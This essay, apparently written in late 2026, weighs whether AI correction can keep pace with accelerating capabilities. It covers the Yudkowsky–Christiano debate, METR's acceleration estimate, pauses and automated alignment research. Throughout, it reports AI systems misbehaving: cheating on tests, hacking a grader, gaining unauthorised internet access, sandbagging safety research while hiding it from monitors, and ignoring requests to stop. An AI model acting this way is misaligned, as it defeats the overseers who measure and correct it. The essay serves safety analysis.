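| Capability gains | Window | Length of a cycle | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original speed | 36 months | 3 months | 12 |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | 3 months | 6 |
| Twice as fast, and AI help halves the cycle | 18 months | 1.5 months | 12 |
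| A sudden jump past the whole window | None | Any length | 0 |

Halving the number of cycles can much more than double the danger. If each cycle has a one-in-four chance of permanently removing a certain fault, the chance that the fault remains is 0.75¹², or about 3 percent, after 12 cycles and 0.75⁶, or about 18 percent, after six. A sudden jump in capability leaves no cycles, so that chance is 100 percent and the developers' only protection is whatever corrigibility they built in beforehand. The early design work of Soares, Hudson and Nayebi would matter most in that situation.

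In the hopeful row of the table, AI help halves the three-month cycle. To do that, AI has to more than double the speed of the work it can help with, because the rest takes as long as before. Suppose coding and experiments take two months, and watching the system in use and deciding what to do takes the third. If AI can speed up only the coding and experiments, it has to make them four times as fast to bring the cycle down to six weeks. If AI can speed up only half the cycle, the total can't fall below six weeks, however fast the AI is.

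Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's programmers. If the rest of their work is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can raise their output. A reader of his analysis calculated that their output could at most double if the other work originally took half their time. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the bottleneck may be less strict in practice, since people can rearrange their work. But finding out why a model misbehaves resembles coding less than most work at AI companies does, so there is reason to doubt that correction will speed up as much as capabilities.

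Steady doubling is also an optimistic assumption. If AI accelerates its own development, the first third of the window might take 12 months, the next six and the last three. Those 21 months leave time for seven cycles, one more than under steady doubling, but four of them come in the first third, when the systems are weakest, and only one in the last. A developer who judged the pace by the first year would greatly overestimate the time left.

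Developers can extend the window at both ends. They can open it earlier by deliberately producing a fault in a weak system, where they can study it safely. Yudkowsky accepted in 2022 that this helps, provided people foresee the right faults and manage to reproduce them. Developers can also keep the window open longer by making a badly motivated AI less able to do harm. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2021 that many safety measures don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For example, to do harm, an AI that only proposes plans has to devise one complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't see where it leads.

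The model's biggest simplification is to treat all faults as if they appeared together. Yudkowsky expects some to appear only in systems that are already too dangerous to correct. He expects one fault, behaving well to deceive the developers, to appear late. If it appears about midway through the sequence, roughly half of the others will first appear when systems may already be hiding their faults. Each fault would then have its own window, and some would have none. Gillen's cargo ship raises a similar problem, since a hundred cycles are little use if the tests can't reveal what is wrong.

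### Six months and one try

In 2018, Yudkowsky thought Christiano was counting on about six months of extra work to make his training scheme reliable. Yudkowsky didn't expect anything so complicated to work on the first, second or tenth try in that time, while rival projects were building their AI as fast as they could. Ten tries in six months would allow about 18 days per try, including corrections.

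Yudkowsky offered a test from ordinary machine learning, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces fake examples and another tries to spot them. He said that in a world where Christiano's plan could succeed, GANs would have worked almost at once and become thoroughly stable within six months. Christiano replied that they had worked almost at once. By their inventor's account, he had them running the night he thought of them, and their later instability was of the kind one would predict on paper. Christiano would have been content if alignment went that well.

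They were describing the same history but disagreed about how reliable a method has to be. Researchers can rerun a GAN that fails, but Yudkowsky is concerned about a failure that leaves nobody able to try again.

By 2022 he treated the deadline and the lack of retries as separate difficulties. He thinks people would work out how to align a superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks either difficulty alone would be very dangerous, and that humanity faces both. He also guessed that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, five others could do it too, so one careful developer couldn't extend the deadline for long.

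This is why a slow takeoff reassures him less than one might expect. It gives people more years to learn, but only from systems on which mistakes are safe. The first attempt on a system where mistakes are dangerous still has to succeed.

Christiano denied that the first attempt has to succeed, because developers can run many experiments on smaller systems whose failures are harmless. He wanted developers to update their alignment methods as they improved the AI, instead of leaving alignment to the end, and he wanted the updates to take little effort compared with the improvements. If they can do this, the six months that Yudkowsky had in mind are only the last part of a much longer period of work.

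His comparison with cryptography explains how this might be possible. An encryption library needs extra work the first few times programmers scale it up, and almost none after that. If alignment is similar, developers need a roughly fixed number of correction cycles and can complete most of them on weak systems. The speed of capability gains would then matter a great deal until the alignment method worked, and much less afterwards. If alignment is different, each new level of capability requires new repairs, and doubling the speed halves the time available for them.

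Christiano gave the favourable case a chance of more than one in three, but he also put significant probability on people needing to make constant ad hoc repairs. He was therefore interested in institutions that would make such repairs feasible. So even in 2018 his optimism depended partly on people having enough time.

Gradual progress makes that time harder to get in one respect. Christiano told an interviewer the same year that the first developers of advanced AI would probably be working in a world full of AI that was almost as good, so they would have little time to pause and couldn't be selective about how they used their systems. A developer who makes one large jump in capability may be far enough ahead to stop and think. With gradual progress, each developer has an aligned predecessor to help with oversight, but also has several competitors close behind.

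### The pace in late 2026

The best measurement of the current pace comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5 after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Its main estimate is that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

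The illustrative model's results vary widely across this range of uncertainty. If gains are 1.3 times as fast as before, the 36-month window shrinks to just under 28 months, enough for nine full cycles. If they are three times as fast, it shrinks to 12 months, enough for four. With the same one-in-four chance of success per cycle, the chance that a fault survives would be about 8 percent in the first case and 32 percent in the second.

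METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that number very uncertain. People still direct the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AI as mostly assisting human researchers, with some signs that models will soon do more on their own.

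In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If the guesses are even roughly right, the gap between 12 times for a person and twice for the company fits Kwa's point about bottlenecks. It also suggests that AI could make alignment researchers feel much faster while shortening a correction cycle by much less.

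METR's estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The first reason is little comfort to anyone worried about correction. If AI improves most at work that is easy to check, it will help more with building capable models than with judging whether a model has a hidden fault.

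METR found no serious bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in that finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Even if he is right, outsiders can't easily check the rest of METR's assessment and have to take its judgment largely on trust.

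Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for sharply accelerated, AI-driven progress. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic warned investors in an early version of its share-offering documents that it might soon reach that threshold, although it had not found that any current model exceeded it. It added that AI could speed up model development beyond its ability to develop and test safety measures. In the window-and-cycle model, this would shrink the window but not the cycle. In the amended filing of November 10, Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and adds that this judgment does not rest on what it has observed in current models.

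It also admitted to investors that it had sometimes been slow to notice past acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's August public risk report had understated the acceleration at the time. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a large speed-up either. A developer that plans for 12 cycles may therefore discover late that it had only six.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano argued for years that AI progress would be gradual enough to manage, but he now thinks people may have very little time. He opened his Hinton Lectures in November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. In the transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says the risk depends on what people do, and puts it at roughly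 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but he sees meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months.

His view has changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Two months before the lectures, he considered sustained acceleration about as likely as not, and by November he put the probability at around two-thirds, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He calls all such numbers subjective, and they are one person's judgment, but they carry some weight because he has followed the question for over a decade and used to be the best-known defender of the view that alignment could keep pace.

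The warning does not require a sudden jump. Each AI model can help a little more than the last to build a better one, so that the steps stay small while the time between them shrinks. Apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. On that podcast, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

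The timing has changed, and the scalable method likened to a cryptography library still hasn't arrived. Christiano told his Toronto audience that training now produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He finds the available fixes promising but partial. This is consistent with his earlier odds, since he never claimed that a scalable method was certain. But it means developers are entering the fastest period of capability gains so far while still needing a correction cycle for each new fault.

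### Can developers buy time?

If capabilities advance too fast to leave enough time for correction, developers could slow them down. A pause adds correction cycles only if people keep finding and repairing faults while capabilities stand still. It also has to include every developer near the frontier, because the time for correction ends when any developer builds a system that nobody can correct. To regain the six cycles lost when the speed of capability gains doubles, all of them would have to pause for 18 months.

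The one clear pause by a leading developer was much shorter. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, describes the changes it made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

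This is good evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure will stop when its containment fails and can make useful changes quickly. But 11 days is about an eighth of a three-month cycle. OpenAI's problem was also unusually clear and had a known fix in the surrounding system. A fault in a model's goals would take longer to find and repair, and the company would have no obvious point at which to declare it fixed.

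More AI companies support a longer slowdown than are taking part in one. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The company told investors that frequent, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier.

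This doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, because releasing a finished model isn't the same as speeding up research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will welcome outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That follows from the competitive pressure Christiano described in 2018. Anthropic's financial commitments add to that pressure, because it needs its next model to sell to meet them. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027.

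Christiano thinks a slowdown will be harder if developers wait. Once a developer has a very powerful system and holds it back for safety, somebody may steal it or the methods for building it, and he doesn't think the leading companies' security is good enough to prevent that. He also doubts that their risk assessments would reveal trouble in time. He would therefore slow down now, while systems are less dangerous, and use the time to build the security and oversight that would make a later stop possible.

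The drawback of stopping early is that developers would spend the extra cycles on weaker systems, which Yudkowsky would expect to lack some of the faults that matter most. Still, the models of 2026 already work around restrictions and ignore some genuine requests to stop, so developers who paused now would have plenty of faults to repair.

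## Which problems should be worked on first?

Few people are able to work on correcting AI, with or without a pause, and what they work on depends on whether they think capability or corrigibility must come first. Those who expect to start from a capable system study how to supervise it, make its training reliable and interpret what happens inside it. Those who think corrigibility must come first work on theory, look for designs that people can understand, or try to delay capability until the theory is ready.

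### Messy and principled AI

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, described this choice in 2017 as a dispute between Christiano and MIRI over two kinds of AI. "Messy" AI comes from a search, such as gradient descent, that keeps whatever works. "Principled" AI would follow from a theory of good reasoning, as some statistical methods follow from probability theory.

MIRI's researchers wanted to understand intelligence in general as well as people understand minimax, the method used by simple chess programs. For each move it could make, the program works out the opponent's strongest reply, then picks the move that leaves it best off. People could have worked out this method by noticing how they think during a game, and if the program gives up a pawn, its programmer can explain why. A neural network trained on millions of games may play better, but nobody chose its method and nobody can easily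 say why it made a particular move. The researchers thought that understanding intelligence this well would give them a reason to expect their AI to be aligned, and they were suspicious of anyone who claimed alignment without such a reason.

Christiano took the field's methods as given partly because there were too few safety researchers to invent a better kind of AI themselves. He also thought that trying hard to align messy AI would be useful whether or not it succeeded, because if it failed for a clear reason, people would know which demands to relax.

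Wei Dai doubted that researchers would ever find such a reason. Efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible minds, so nobody will prove them impossible. Dai expected them to need more time and money than unsafe AIs for many messy reasons, and he thought ruling out a few approaches would provide little evidence about the rest.

Christiano argues that MIRI's work on agent foundations, the study of idealised agents, postpones the key difficulties. This work often starts with a perfectly rational agent and asks which decision theory the agent should follow, or how the agent should reason about a world that contains it. An assistant can book people's flights the way they like even if they have no decision theory. Taylor knew of no clear argument that solving these puzzles is a step towards an AI that does what its user wants. Someone could solve them all and still not know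 how to give a neural network any particular aim.

MIRI's side can reply that developers can't train towards something they don't understand. According to Taylor, researchers who skip a puzzle tend to hide it inside the system. For example, they could train a network to predict which mathematical statements are true. The network may do well, but they will have learned little about how to reason about an unproved statement. Similarly, a model could learn to pass every test of corrigibility while its developers remained unsure what the tests measured.

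The leading systems of 2026 are messy, as Christiano expected. Their messiness makes a theory of principled AI harder to apply, but it doesn't answer MIRI's reply, because developers still can't say what a trained model is aiming at.

The two sides were closer on tasks whose results nobody can easily check. Taylor called a task a "learning problem" if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of work, as they can with a forecast of tomorrow's traffic. Judging how a new city will suit its residents in fifty years doesn't qualify. Some ways of reasoning carry over from learning problems to other tasks, as when scientists make sound predictions about galaxies that nobody can visit. Developers could search for an agent that reasons this way by testing candidates on small tasks, but they might find one with aims of its own. Taylor reported that Christiano mostly agreed and favoured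 a theoretical approach. She imagined theorists finding a sound method that was far too slow to use, and Christiano's training scheme turning it into a fast one.

### Do present systems give useful feedback?

If today's models fail in the same ways that more dangerous ones will, researchers should spend their time on experiments. Christiano debated this with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in December 2022.

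Alfour thought that ideas such as corrigibility were too large and abstract to study directly, and that people are bad at breaking such ideas into parts without plenty of measurements, citing psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples. He also expected systems to change qualitatively once they left the laboratory. For example, an agent that can keep notes on the internet might start storing part of its knowledge there, and a tool that examines only the agent's neural network would miss it.

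Christiano replied that researchers can already produce reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, and can measure whether a remedy works. He expected those lessons to apply to an AI that might seize power for the sake of its reward. He was less sure about an AI that behaves well only until it can pursue other aims, but thought that if this turned out to be a real problem, researchers could probably study it in advance. To study the hidden notes, he said, they could build a system that hides information in this way and see whether their tools find it. He kept asking why such changes would arrive just as AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Alfour answered that they could come somewhat earlier and still leave too little time to study them.

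Alfour and Christiano also discussed an AI that makes plans while people and a second AI supervise it. In Alfour's example, the supervisors can judge plans that reach one day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something that will do harm in its third year, and the supervisors approve it. Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability. In his design, the planner and supervisor are two parts of one network and see the same data, so whatever taught the planner to look further ahead should also help the supervisor. He thought the hard case was one where the network has the information that a plan is harmful and uses it to plan, but not to answer the supervisor's questions.

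Experiments since then mostly support Christiano on reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues measured how a frontier model's focus on its grader grew during training, which is the kind of feedback Christiano expected. But models now often recognise when they are being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2022.

Christiano was too hopeful about how people would respond to warning signs. He expected them to persuade the leading companies to slow down, and guessed at a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. Alfour doubted that an AI would try anything serious before it could succeed. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* recounts that by September 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the system that graded them,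 and investigators had linked OpenAI agents to attacks on outside companies. Contrary to Alfour's guess, the AIs did misbehave early enough for people to learn from it, but OpenAI's pause that month lasted only 11 days.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

The strongest form of putting capability first is to build AI that can do the alignment research itself. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in a very short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Developers who reached it would achieve at least as much as people alone could have, and much sooner. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*,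 he adds that if the problem needs a lot of labour quickly, the alternative to automating the research is to hold capabilities back a very long way.

Developers who plan to use AI to solve alignment must trust it to some degree before the research begins. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than any human genius, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI until someone has solved alignment. One reader of the book replied that a much less capable AI would be enough. In this reader's view, if developers could trust AI agents with year-long machine-learning projects, those agents could align a slightly more capable successor, which could align the next.

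The commenter Vaniver answered that an agent people can trust for a year is closer to a solution than to a starting point, because Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. Programmers can check whether a model has altered the tests, but it is much harder to check whether a change in training makes the next model follow instructions or makes it better at avoiding oversight.

How much developers need to trust an AI therefore depends on the task. If a hidden test can show whether a method works, they can use an AI they don't trust and watch it for cheating. If only judgment can determine this, they need an AI that is honest and has good judgment. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends using AI first for experimental work, including experiments that improve how people evaluate research.

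In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents write the case that each new generation of AI is safe, and take over the research once they outperform people at every part of it. They argue that this plan could convince developers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

One reason is that the agents' mistakes would be related. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents share weights and training data, and that their studies share methods. A safety case could therefore be wrong even if every study in it was reported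 accurately, and adding more copies of the same agent would do little to help.

### Repairing faults that people can measure

The best evidence for the plan comes from the study whose monitor caught AI researchers cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the attempts and kept one test hidden. The agents saw their scores, shared results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

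The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on a single test. The program measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of the results, which is based on their product. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

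For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on the hidden test, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

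The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 runs that started from a person's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own.

Another part of the study comes closer to Christiano's picture of one AI aligning the next. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to align. This version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

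This makes it more plausible that an AI can help align a slightly stronger one, but Sonnet 5 was improving its score on that same audit. Sonnet 5 also started from an early version that had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the faults they measured, and they didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning.

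None of the ten faults is resistance to correction or shutdown. Power seeking and deception are the closest, but a model could improve on both without helping its overseers find mistakes in its goals. If AI can repair whatever people can measure, people should spend more of their own time working out how to measure what nobody can measure yet. Corrigibility in the broad sense is a good candidate. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

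They also expect repairs to become slower. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so the AI researchers could no longer test hundreds of remedies at 30 minutes each. Meanwhile, capabilities, which are easier to measure, would keep improving.

This kind of research has become cheap. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by relying on the weaker supervisor, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The problem matters for oversight, but the researchers could score every attempt because they had the correct answers, which overseers of a system more capable than themselves may not have.

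### Judging research that people can't score

Models do much worse when they have to judge ideas without a test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and one proposal had scored clearly higher.

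The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60 percent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would match the experts' choice 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. But the results give no sign that models skilled at other work also judge research well.

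The experts are an uncertain standard too, since they agreed only an estimated 53 percent of the time before discussion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model had used little reasoning and no web search, so both might do better with more time. Even so, the low agreement gives some support to those who want more theory first, because developers will struggle to train good judgment into an AI if experts can't agree on which work is good.

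AI is already ahead of human experts on experiments with measurable results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The models designed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human expert with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Unlike the models in TASTE, it could learn from each experiment, so the two results don't show that safety research is harder in general. They do suggest that a company that handed its research to AI today would speed up capabilities more than the parts of safety research that depend on judgment.

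People would also have trouble following the work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which AI agents did alignment research. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and people who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and the researchers found it hard to predict when they would.

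A model may also put less effort into safety research. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written digest of an OpenAI report, states that the model completed 40 percent fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research rather than capabilities research. According to the digest, the model invented obstacles and dropped working solutions without alerting the monitors that read its reasoning. If the digest is accurate, developers can't assume that an AI that works well on other problems will work equally well on its own correction.

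Supporters of AI-run research needn't believe it will solve everything. In one online exchange, a researcher guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done well with the help of powerful AIs, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50 percent to 5 percent. Another researcher thought this far too optimistic because the proposed methods would tend to fail together. He would rather have people work now on an AI with a limited task and a design they understand.

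### Writing the rules before the models

Before they build a model, developers can also decide what they will require of it. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft's models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and neither customers nor users can override this rule. Digital Trends adds that a model should fail a task rather than break the code. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and it plans to use a revised version from 2027.

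Microsoft's code of conduct puts corrigibility first as a requirement but doesn't supply a method. A written rule is still useful early on, because developers can train models on documents that explain it. This kind of training made test models much less likely to resist shutdown. Microsoft also seems willing to accept a narrower system in return for control, a sacrifice that Christiano hoped to avoid. The company recognises that the wording needs work and, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, asks the public where the language is "too loose to evaluate".

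### The case for a halt

Some people conclude that no research programme can be ready in time, so the first task is to stop the development of superhuman AI. A comment in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* argues that if an AI is very good at steering the world towards a goal, everyone's survival depends on whether that goal happens to allow it. If the AI isn't very good at this, nobody will be able to use it to align an AI that later becomes far smarter than people. The commenter wants nobody to build superhuman AI until there are much wiser researchers, which would probably take centuries.

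The AIs doing useful alignment research in 2026 fall between these two cases, since METR doesn't think they could cause a catastrophe. But they have so far succeeded only on the measurable part of the problem, so their success doesn't refute the claim that weak AI can't do the rest.

*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* describes MIRI's leaders as about 99 percent sure of disaster. They want to stop research on general AI entirely and expect to fail, but consider every other strategy worse. The essay points out that Christiano and Rohin Shah, who know the arguments equally well, give much lower estimates. That disagreement is a good reason to doubt the 99 percent figure, but a much smaller risk could still justify a halt if the extra time made correction more likely to succeed. Even Christiano, with his lower estimate, now favours slowing down.

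The two sides would use a halt differently. MIRI's would spend the time on understanding, and Christiano's on better security and oversight.

### Which work suits which conditions?

The choice depends largely on how fast capabilities grow and on whether faults show up while people can still correct them. If faults appear early, experiments on real models are the best use of time. If they appear late, tests on weak models will miss them, and researchers will need theory or designs they understand. Faster growth leaves fewer rounds of correction, which makes help from AI more valuable but leaves less time to check it.

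Some work is useful in most of these situations. Christiano told AI Impacts that even if iterated amplification isn't the answer, it probably shares problems with whatever approach turns out to be. Better ways to see what a model is aiming at, for example, would help people repairing today's models as well as people deciding whether to continue after a halt.

Capability gains are now fast by recent standards, and some faults are getting harder to detect. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* argues that tests probably become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores on alignment tests mean developers are losing ground.

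| Capability gains | Faults appear | Work to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Early | Test and repair real models, and improve supervision as they grow more capable |
| Slow | Late | Develop theory and understandable designs, and reproduce expected faults in weak models |
| Fast | Early | Let AI repair measurable faults while people write new tests, and pause when repairs fall behind |
| Fast | Late | Halt or slow capability gains, and use the time for theory, reading models' internals and security |
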